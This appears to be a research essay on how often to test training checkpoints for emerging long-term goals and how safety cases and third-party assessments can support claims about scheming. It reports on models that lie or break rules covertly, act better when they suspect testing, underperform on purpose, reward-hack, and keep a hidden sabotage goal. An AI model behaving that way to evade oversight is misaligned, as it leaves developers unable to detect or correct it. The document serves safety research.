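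Small tests are better for finding excursions. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 trials over a 10,000-step training run, and the model misbehaves 1% of the time during 100 of those steps.

| Checkpoints tested | Trials at each | Chance of seeing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 20% |
| 100 | 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 63% |

With 20 checkpoints, the tests usually miss the excursion, while with 100, exactly one test falls inside it. Dividing the same trials among more than 100 checkpoints doesn't improve detection, because about 100 trials fall inside the excursion either way. The best spacing for detection is therefore about the width of the shortest excursion that the developer wants to find. A low upper limit at any particular checkpoint still requires many trials at that checkpoint.

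### Noise between neighbouring checkpoints

The calculations so far assume that a normal model never shows the behaviour. If it sometimes does, the developer has to distinguish an excursion from ordinary variation between checkpoints.

*MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) separates two causes of this variation. Training keeps changing the parameters, so neighbouring checkpoints really do differ, and scores also depend on which answers the tester happens to sample. More trials reduce only the sampling variation. The differences between checkpoints are real changes in g, the rate of goal-relevant behaviour, so the developer's tolerance e must be large enough to include them. Testing the same checkpoint twice helps to separate the two causes, because any difference between those results must come from the test.

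Real differences between checkpoints can last throughout pretraining. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, with checkpoints saved every several hundred to about a thousand steps. Scores on most kinds of task kept rising and falling, and many individual answers alternated between right and wrong long after early training. The larger models were no steadier. Over the last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model's checkpoints, the standard deviation of its scores was 2.9 percentage points on multiple-choice questions but only 0.6 on the average over all tasks. If scores on a test of goals varied as much as those on the multiple-choice questions, they would often exceed a tolerance of 1 percentage point without any important change in the model.

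Other measurements showed less variation. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Signal and Noise* that scores on a set of science questions varied within a range of 1.7 percentage points over the final 30 checkpoints of models with 1 billion parameters. They also found that tests that were noisier near the end of a run tended to vary more between runs with different seeds. A developer can therefore use a single run to estimate how noisy a test is.

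Small tests can make a stable model look unstable. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports scores from 14 to 19 on a 19-case test in the two reinforcement learning runs behind Copilot's released models, with swings between nearby checkpoints. A model that never changed and had a 90% chance of passing each case would score 14 or lower about 3.5% of the time, or about once in 30 checkpoints. But each run also had a continuous series of checkpoints that scored at least 18, which suggests that some of the variation was real. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) mentions a test whose ranking changed when he expanded it from 36 samples to 500. At rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 36 samples and 4 with 500.

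*SafeBranch* (2026) shows why a real excursion is hard to recognise. When agents were trained to act safely in a simulated environment, one method's safety score dipped at step 70 and reached its best value at step 90. This could be an excursion lasting a few tens of steps. But the test had only 32 tasks, which gives a margin of error of up to 17 percentage points, and the training used only one seed.

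*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, removed several two-answer tests from its pretraining evaluations because models usually oscillated between giving mostly one answer and mostly the other. The choice between "coins now" and "coins later" has the same form, so an apparent change of goal could be a shift in which answer the model gives by default. Reversing the order of the options on half of the prompts would help detect such a shift.

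Wang, Tian and colleagues reduce noise by averaging the parameters of several recent checkpoints and testing the resulting model. On 13 of 14 benchmarks, averaging four checkpoints made scores rise more steadily over training. This is useful for following a trend, but it can't rule out an excursion, because training never produced the averaged model and averaging could remove a behaviour that only one of the four checkpoints had.

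### The shortest change a schedule assumes

Any rule for spacing tests assumes a minimum plausible length for an excursion. Testing every 100 steps is enough to catch every excursion only if none lasts less than 100 steps, so the developer needs some reason to believe that none does.

Past experience is one possible reason to expect transitions to take longer than w steps. If researchers have measured N comparable transitions and all of them took longer than w steps, then by the same arithmetic as for trials, up to about 3/N of future transitions may still be shorter. This limit is 10% with 30 past transitions and 1% with 300. Even if each transition had only a 1% chance of being shorter than w steps, a run with 20 transitions would have an 18% chance of containing at least one that short.

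The existing evidence falls well short of this. Researchers have closely timed only three changes in the fine-tuning experiments. For N = 3, the exact upper limit is 63%, and all three changes took six steps or fewer anyway. Deng and colleagues' data on 325 reward-hacking runs show when the rises began but not how long they took. If every rise were measured and none were shorter than w, the limit would be about 0.9%. That figure would be too low if some runs had nearly identical settings, because those runs would add less information.

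The past cases must also come from the same population as the future ones. Hundreds of wide transitions in small coding models would not show how quickly a beyond-episode goal could form in a much larger model. The developer also should not count transitions that earlier researchers saw only through coarse tests, because those tests could not have recorded a narrow width.

### Even, front-loaded and event-triggered schedules

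Biderman and colleagues saved each Pythia model 154 times, at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Researchers often test only some of these checkpoints. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used 20, with gaps that roughly doubled, including one from step 64,000 to step 128,000. A randomly timed excursion of 1,000 steps would have had about a 6% chance of including one of those tests, compared with about 13% if the 20 tests had been evenly spaced.

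Front-loading works poorly for long-term goals, because these probably require abilities that develop late in training. A third option is to test more often after events that might change the model's behaviour, such as new training data, a change in the learning rate or a jump in reward. Internal monitors could also trigger extra tests.

The table compares three ways to place 50 tests in a 10,000-step run with four such events, all after step 1,000. The front-loaded schedule tests every 40 steps up to step 1,000 and every 360 steps after that. The event-triggered schedule has ten tests spaced 20 steps apart after each event and spreads the other ten over the run.

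| Schedule | 20-step excursion at a random time | 200-step excursion at a random time | 20-step excursion soon after an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Front-loaded | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Event-triggered | 10% | About 35% | 100% |

All three schedules detect very short excursions that start at random times equally well. As long as the tests are at least 20 steps apart, each one covers 20 possible starting steps, wherever the developer puts it. Concentrating tests around events therefore doesn't make these excursions harder to detect, but it leaves wide gaps in which a longer excursion could go unnoticed.

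Events are also imperfect triggers for extra tests, because a reward hack can spread without one, and the change may be well under way by the time reward jumps. After a change of data, the first extra test has to come very soon, since training on bad medical advice changed most of Schreiber and Goldstein's models almost at once. To deal with late triggers, the developer can save copies of the model often and delete them only after the next clean test. When a trigger occurs, the developer can then test the copies saved before it.

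The Copilot developers used a related schedule to look for good checkpoints. They tested every 100 steps and considered testing every 10 steps around promising results. For safety tests, a developer would test more closely around bad results instead. This search misses an excursion that starts and ends between two of the coarse tests, because no bad result prompts the closer tests.

Little change between recent checkpoints isn't a good reason to widen the gaps either. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) tested how well the last five changes in the parameters predicted the next five, using Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. The large weight matrices, which do most of the model's computation, were mostly unpredictable as a whole, although small groups of weights were predictable for a time. This is only indirect evidence, because parameters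 can move unpredictably without changing a model's goals.

Some companies set their evaluation schedules by the calendar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, commits to reporting evaluation results internally at least every six months for its most advanced models. A whole training run could fit within six months, and the review criticises the interval for having no connection to the amount of computation used in training.

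### Storage and testing costs

Saving checkpoints takes fairly little storage for small models. At 2 bytes per parameter, a 12-billion-parameter model takes up 24 gigabytes, so the 154 checkpoints in the Pythia schedule need about 3.7 terabytes. A trillion-parameter model would take up 2 terabytes per checkpoint, or a petabyte for 500 checkpoints. Restarting training from a checkpoint also requires the optimiser's state, and saving it can make each checkpoint several times larger.

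The work of testing depends mainly on how long the answers are. With 1,000-token answers, 345,000 trials produce 345 million tokens. With 100,000-token agent tasks, they produce 34.5 billion, and someone also has to grade the results. One-word choices avoid most of this work because the developer can read their probabilities directly.

These requirements apply to a single run, and developers often train many times before releasing a model. The first of the two Copilot models took 173 reinforcement learning runs and several times as many evaluation runs to choose checkpoints. A developer could limit the full schedule to the run that leads to the released model and any earlier runs from which that model inherited its parameters.

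### A plan for a 10,000-step run

Suppose a developer is planning 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning with four scheduled changes to the data or learning rate. Before training starts, the developer decides on the test prompts, which behaviour to count and how to respond if it occurs. They then combine large tests, which give low upper limits on the behaviour's rate, with small tests that screen the steps in between.

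| Tests | Checkpoints | Trials at each | Total trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test every 200 steps | 50 | 6,900 | 345,000 |
| Screening every 20 steps in between | 450 | 100 | 45,000 |
| Extra screening every 2 steps for 40 steps after each scheduled change | 72 | 100 | 7,200 |
| Reserve for following up on alarms | As needed | As needed | 20,000 |

The total is about 417,000 trials. The screening tests account for about an eighth of them but provide nearly all of the plan's ability to find short excursions. If the behaviour occurs in any screening test, the developer stops deleting copies, runs larger tests on that checkpoint and its neighbours, and searches the training transcripts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators do this search and also test intermediate checkpoints.

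If no test shows the behaviour, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its rate was at most 0.1% at each of the 50 fully tested checkpoints. For the steps in between, the developer can state only the chance that the plan would have detected a particular kind of change.

| Change | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Lasting rise to 0.1%, still present at the next full test | 99.9% |
| 3% of trials for 20 steps | About 96% |
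| 1% of trials for 100 steps | Over 99% |
| 1% of trials for 20 steps | About 67% |
| 50% of trials for 5 steps, soon after a scheduled change | Nearly 100% |
| 50% of trials for 5 steps, at any other time | About 25% |

These figures assume that a normal model never shows the behaviour. If it does so in 1% of trials, the developer can't treat every occurrence as an alarm. Raising an alarm only at five or more occurrences in 100 trials would give about 1.5 false alarms over the 450 regular screening tests. A single screening test would then have a 95% chance of detecting the excursion only if the rate had risen to about 9%.

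The plan would not rule out a change that lasted five steps at an unexpected moment, or a goal that doesn't affect behaviour on the chosen prompts. If the last trusted checkpoint came at step 6,000, running more trials on later checkpoints would not provide trustworthy evidence that such goals were absent.

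## How a safety argument can state what the checkpoints show

A testing plan gives a developer results and detection rates, but to persuade anyone else that a training run was safe, the developer also has to show what follows from them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies safety cases to development, including training and fine-tuning, so a developer could write one for a run that is still in progress.

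### Five premises

An argument that a run never produced a beyond-episode goal needs these premises:

1. Detection: the tests reveal beyond-episode goals in models that lack situational awareness.
2. Results: every tested checkpoint up to the last trusted one passes.
3. Gaps: nothing relevant to the model's goals changed between tested checkpoints.
4. Dating: the last trusted checkpoint comes before the model could hide a goal.
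5. Later training: nothing after that checkpoint created the goal.

If all five premises are true, the final model lacks one of Carlsmith's requirements for scheming. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) breaks the risk into three probabilities: that a system can scheme, that it will if it can, and that it causes an unacceptable outcome if it does. The five premises bear only on the second. Balesni and colleagues think no safety case can currently rest mainly on this probability, because researchers don't agree on how to make a strong argument for alignment or whether one is possible. They would use such an argument to support a case based on what the model can't do or on measures that control it. Their definition of scheming also includes goals a model picks up from its context after deployment, which tests of training checkpoints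 can't rule out.

To support the detection premise, a developer can train copies of an early checkpoint to have a beyond-episode goal and check whether the tests detect it. A copy that has the goal and still passes would refute the premise for goals of that kind. Unexpected behavior in real use would also weaken the premise. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. Such failures don't necessarily indicate a long-term goal, but they show that the earlier evaluations were incomplete.

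The results premise needs the least argument because the developer can state an upper limit on the behaviour's rate at each checkpoint. A confirmed rate above the tolerance would refute the premise.

The evidence for the premise about the gaps between tested checkpoints is indirect. It might include unchanged training data and graders, an internal measure that stayed within a range set in advance, and training transcripts with no trace of the behaviour. A rehearsal in which the behaviour rose and fell within the length of one gap would seriously weaken the premise, and an excursion found at any extra checkpoint would refute it.

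The dating premise is partly circular, because a low awareness score is trustworthy only if the model couldn't yet fake one. Balesni and colleagues' main proposal against deliberate underperformance could help. The developer would fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint on correct answers to half of the awareness questions, then test it on the other half. This should make it hard for a model that had been underperforming deliberately to continue, unless it can resist the training.

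If a model behaves better because it suspects a test, the developer has placed the last trusted checkpoint too late. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research that found this effect in trained models. A model took more covert actions, such as lying or breaking rules, when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from its written reasoning, and fewer when they added such remarks. Training against scheming may itself make the last trusted checkpoint earlier. Apollo Research reports that after such training, the share of samples in which o4-mini explicitly reasoned about being evaluated rose from 0.9% to 5.5%, and o3's share rose from 2.3% to 4.5%.

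The developer has no trusted goal tests to support the premise about later training, so the support has to come from how training works. Balesni and colleagues describe a general method in which researchers guess which properties of training might produce signs of scheming, check these guesses in settings where the signs are easier to see, and then train the real model without the harmful properties. One of their examples is evidence that a training process makes models myopic, meaning they care only about the very near future. The method works only if researchers have examined most plausible properties and the results carry over to the real run.

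In experiments that The Decoder describes, researchers trained a model for safety, but further training for performance alone made deceptive actions more common again. They also gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical successor. Alignment training suppressed the goal, but adversarial prompts brought it back. A goal that seems to disappear between two tests may therefore still be there.

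### Three claims a developer could make

A developer who can't defend all five premises can make a narrower claim.

| Claim | Premises it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant change anywhere in the run | All five | Nothing |
| No lasting switch before the last trusted checkpoint | Detection, results and dating | Temporary changes, and all later training |
| No change of at least a stated width before the last trusted checkpoint, at a stated confidence | Detection, results and dating, plus a suitable testing schedule | Shorter or rarer changes, and all later training |

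No one can currently defend the claim about the whole run for a large model. Defending it would require either a proven limit on the effect of every update or trustworthy tests at every step. Researchers have proven such limits only for small networks and single layers, and tests late in training can't be trusted because of the model's situational awareness.

The claim about lasting switches doesn't depend on the gaps premise, because a trustworthy test at the next checkpoint would reveal the switch however quickly it happened. I think this is the most useful claim for a developer to aim for, because it establishes whether the model had a beyond-episode goal at the last point where it could not have hidden one.

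The claim's main weakness is the gap after the last trusted checkpoint, when a goal could form and become hidden before the next test. The developer could save a copy of the model at every step then and test the earliest copies first, since these are the most likely to be trustworthy. The claim also doesn't cover goals that training suppressed but didn't remove before the last trusted checkpoint. Adversarial prompts at that checkpoint might bring some of these back, as they did with the sabotage goal.

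The claim about width covers some temporary changes. Using the plan for a 10,000-step run, with the last trusted checkpoint at step 6,000, a developer could write: "Up to step 6,000, the model never showed the behaviour in 3% of trials for 20 steps or longer. If it had, our tests would have had about a 96% chance of detecting it." This is much weaker than a claim about the whole run, but it covers temporary changes that the claim about lasting switches leaves out, so a developer has reason to make both the width claim and the lasting-switch claim.

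The developer should choose the width before training and explain why shorter changes are unlikely or tolerable. For a width of 20 steps, it would be hard to argue that shorter changes are unlikely, because some dispositions changed within about six steps in the fine-tuning experiments. It might be easier to argue that they are tolerable if the developer can show that such brief goals have no lasting effect, but nobody has shown this for beyond-episode goals.

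### Apollo Research's training-run assessments

Intermediate checkpoints can also be useful to someone who isn't trying to prove that a goal was absent. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outside assessors search these checkpoints for evidence that later training might remove. The proposal covers post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining.

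Apollo Research reasons that a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses when to misbehave well enough to do nothing blatant under effective oversight. Its reasoning must also be so hard to understand that testers can't work out what it would have done in other circumstances. The final model may meet both conditions even if an earlier one did not. A model that has just started to play along with training for strategic reasons may still need to write out its plan, or may misjudge when anyone is watching.

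This evidence could fade for several reasons. With practice, a model may no longer need to spell out a familiar strategy, especially if training penalises long answers. Training a model to sound harmless may change how it words its reasoning. Training also punishes clumsy misbehaviour, so the model may end up misbehaving only when it has a very good opportunity.

Apollo Research considers it likely that scheming is much easier to detect during training than afterwards, but says it is very uncertain about this. It would want assessments during training even if this were only plausible. One advocate puts the probability at more than about 50% that scheming, if it arose, would be detectable at some point in post-training and much harder to detect in the final model. Apollo Research also accepts that scheming could emerge without being detectable at any stage, in which case these assessments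 wouldn't help. Undetectable scheming seems most likely if the goal formed in pretraining, when the model has no written reasoning to inspect.

In checkpoint evaluations, one of the proposal's three levels of access, assessors test intermediate models without seeing the training data. They look mainly for strategic compliance with training, power-seeking and long-term goals, any of which might rise and then become undetectable. Apollo Research would also track faults such as ignoring instructions, but considers a rise and fall in these a weaker sign of scheming. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and return the transcripts, or let assessors query the checkpoints directly. Apollo Research prefers direct access because assessors can then follow up on what they find, but says developers could start with the fixed tests right away.

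Data inspections cover fine-tuning datasets, reinforcement learning tasks, reward models, and the model's answers during training. Checkpoint tests can show that a model strategically pretends to be aligned on those tests. They can't show whether it also did so during training and earned reward for it, which would be more worrying. An inspection could also find the cause. A single faulty dataset is probably easier to fix than a weak pressure spread over hundreds of tasks.

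Apollo Research suggests starting with two checkpoints that are very close together in training but behave very differently, for example in how often they mention long-term goals. To limit how much it shares, the developer would hand over only the training data from between them. This would be a good way to explain a lasting change in behavior. But if the behavior changes and then changes back between two checkpoints, they will look alike, so nobody would choose to inspect the data between them.

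Another suggestion from Apollo Research is more promising for detecting temporary changes. Assessors would write grading prompts that look for strategic compliance, the developer would run them on its private data, and only the scores would leave the company. If the developer had stored every training answer, the grading could cover every step, though this would not detect a goal that had no effect on the answers. Apollo Research adds that assessors would almost certainly need to see some of the raw data to write good prompts.

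In process reviews, the developer records each intervention during the run and what prompted it. Suppose a developer sees alarming reasoning, trains the model on more pleasant reasoning, and repeats this whenever the problem returns. Each fix may be sensible, but Apollo Research warns that enough of them become hard to distinguish from training the model to hide its reasoning.

These records could be very useful for the gaps premise. If staff recorded that they noticed a behaviour at step 4,300 and trained it away by step 4,360, that entry would reveal an excursion even if no scheduled test took place during it. But the records would include only what someone noticed, and Apollo Research says nobody yet knows how much of this corrective pressure is acceptable.

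Apollo Research gives several reasons to have outsiders assess models for scheming. Developers have little commercial reason to look for scheming that doesn't show in the final product, and the evidence is too sensitive to publish, so other people can't check a developer's own conclusion. The assessments can run alongside training, so they need not delay a release. The main obstacles are trade secrets and a lack of test cases. No one has yet seen a schemer arise in ordinary training, so assessors can't be sure that their methods would detect one.

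### What a clean search is worth

One clear finding, such as a checkpoint that reasons about protecting a long-term goal from training, is enough to disprove a claim that nothing changed, even if assessors left many other checkpoints untested. They would still have to rule out a false alarm, since o3's growing tendency to reason about its graders did not reliably predict misbehaviour.

Clean test results are stronger evidence when the tests were more likely to detect a problem. Suppose that, before testing, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance of a 20-step excursion at a rate of 3%. The plan for a 10,000-step run would detect such an excursion about 96% of the time, so clean results would reduce that probability to about 0.4%. The plan has only about a 25% chance of detecting a five-step excursion at a rate of 50% if it occurs at a time unrelated to any scheduled change. Clean results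 would then reduce the same initial 10% to only 7.7%.

Doubts about the tests limit what more testing can achieve. If there is a 20% chance that the tests can't detect this kind of goal at all, the probability of the 20-step excursion falls only to about 2.5%. Even unlimited trials at every step would not reduce it below about 2.2%. Beyond a certain point, the developer would do better to spend money checking the tests against models known to have the goal than testing more checkpoints.

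Clean results from late checkpoints are even weaker evidence. Balesni and colleagues point out that a schemer might act on only one in 10,000 of its good opportunities. It would be unlikely to get caught in testing but could act in deployment, where it would have many more opportunities. A full test of 6,900 trials would have only about a 50% chance of including at least one such action, assuming the model considered every trial a real and worthwhile opportunity.

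### Safety cases and reviews so far

Several published safety arguments depend on something like the interpolation premise, but none of those described below justifies it for a model's goals. Balesni and colleagues come closest to stating it. To catch models that underperform on purpose, they suggest testing a series of models at regular intervals of general ability and investigating any unexpected drop or plateau in a dangerous skill. This works only if abilities grow predictably from one model to the next, developers can forecast that growth accurately, and the models differ only in size and the amount of computation. They list these as assumptions a developer would have to justify, and they note that some abilities may emerge abruptly. Their proposal also compares the abilities of separate models, so justifying its assumptions would not show that one model's goals stayed the same between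 two checkpoints.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined Google DeepMind's published safety argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and that its tests showed Gemini did not have both. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. They concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini could not reliably do the particular tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the corresponding abilities in real use. They also found no proof ruling out that the model had deliberately underperformed.

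Choosing the last trusted checkpoint based on a low awareness score is risky. Even if the score is good evidence that the model fails those awareness tests, it may not be good evidence that the model can't hide a goal.

Barrett and colleagues also questioned how long DeepMind's conclusion would stay valid. According to Gemini's model card, if a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular test will too. This assumption is about abilities, and the reviewers object that developers are actively trying to increase many of them. They recommend that a safety case state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. A developer could likewise list in advance the events, such as a faulty grader or an unexplained jump in reward, that would invalidate a claim about untested training steps.

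### Evidence that developers collect during training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* is more directly about training runs. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and concentrate on alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it doesn't claim to have a complete one. The guidelines recommend tamper-proof storage for agents' transcripts, which would help anyone who later had to investigate what happened between two tested checkpoints.

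OpenAI also tracks automated warnings of misaligned behaviour across the steps of reinforcement learning, and says they inform its decisions to continue, modify or pause a run. These warnings can cover the steps between saved checkpoints, so they are a valuable addition to scheduled tests. But OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour. Ordinary training tasks may also never offer a trade that would reveal a beyond-episode goal.

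OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. But during training it relies more on isolating and monitoring models, because it can't yet fully rely on their alignment. An argument based on containment doesn't need the interpolation premise. If the barriers would hold whatever the model's goals, the developer doesn't have to know which goals it had between tests. The argument weakens once the developer gives the model more access.

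In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study model behaviour and check its safeguards. Smaller runs can reveal problems, but reward hacking and emergent misalignment both vary enough between runs that finding no problems in a smaller run can't establish what will happen in the larger one.

Outside assessors have also started to examine training. In July 2026, Apollo Research compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release checkpoints and recent models. Its *Scheming research* reports no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models it used as baselines. In a pilot agreed in November, Apollo Research will use selected OpenAI checkpoints, training data and records of interventions to assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions. Mowshowitz reports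 that the pilot involves six people for four months, and that METR, another evaluation organisation, will be able to sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

These assessments could provide evidence about the gaps and later training, but their terms limit what a clean result would show. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo Research's access covers only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, which can also withhold information for reasons such as security. A clean report on the agreed periods would not support a claim about the rest of the run. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the assessors' access as very narrow.

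Apollo Research cites the "training monitoring" in Anthropic's alignment risk update for its Mythos model as an example of a developer doing parts of a training-run assessment itself. The citation doesn't include how often Anthropic tested the model or what Anthropic inferred about the steps between tests, so it is not evidence that Anthropic has defended an interpolation premise.

### Testing intervals in safety frameworks

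METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' general safety policies typically call for evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is narrower. Its risk assessments apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, so the framework isn't designed to cover every intermediate checkpoint.

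Some testing schedules depend on compute instead of time. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum post on OpenAI's first safety framework, describes a commitment to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, another commentary, notes that in-context learning emerged over a fivefold increase in compute, and argues that a dangerous change could occur over a threefold increase or less. For a model of fixed size, Olsson and colleagues' main window, from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, is only a twofold increase in compute.

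An interval of one doubling is also very wide late in a run. If every step uses the same amount of computation, the last doubling of a 100,000-step run begins at step 50,000. A developer who tested at steps 50,000 and 100,000 would satisfy the rule but leave almost half of the run untested.
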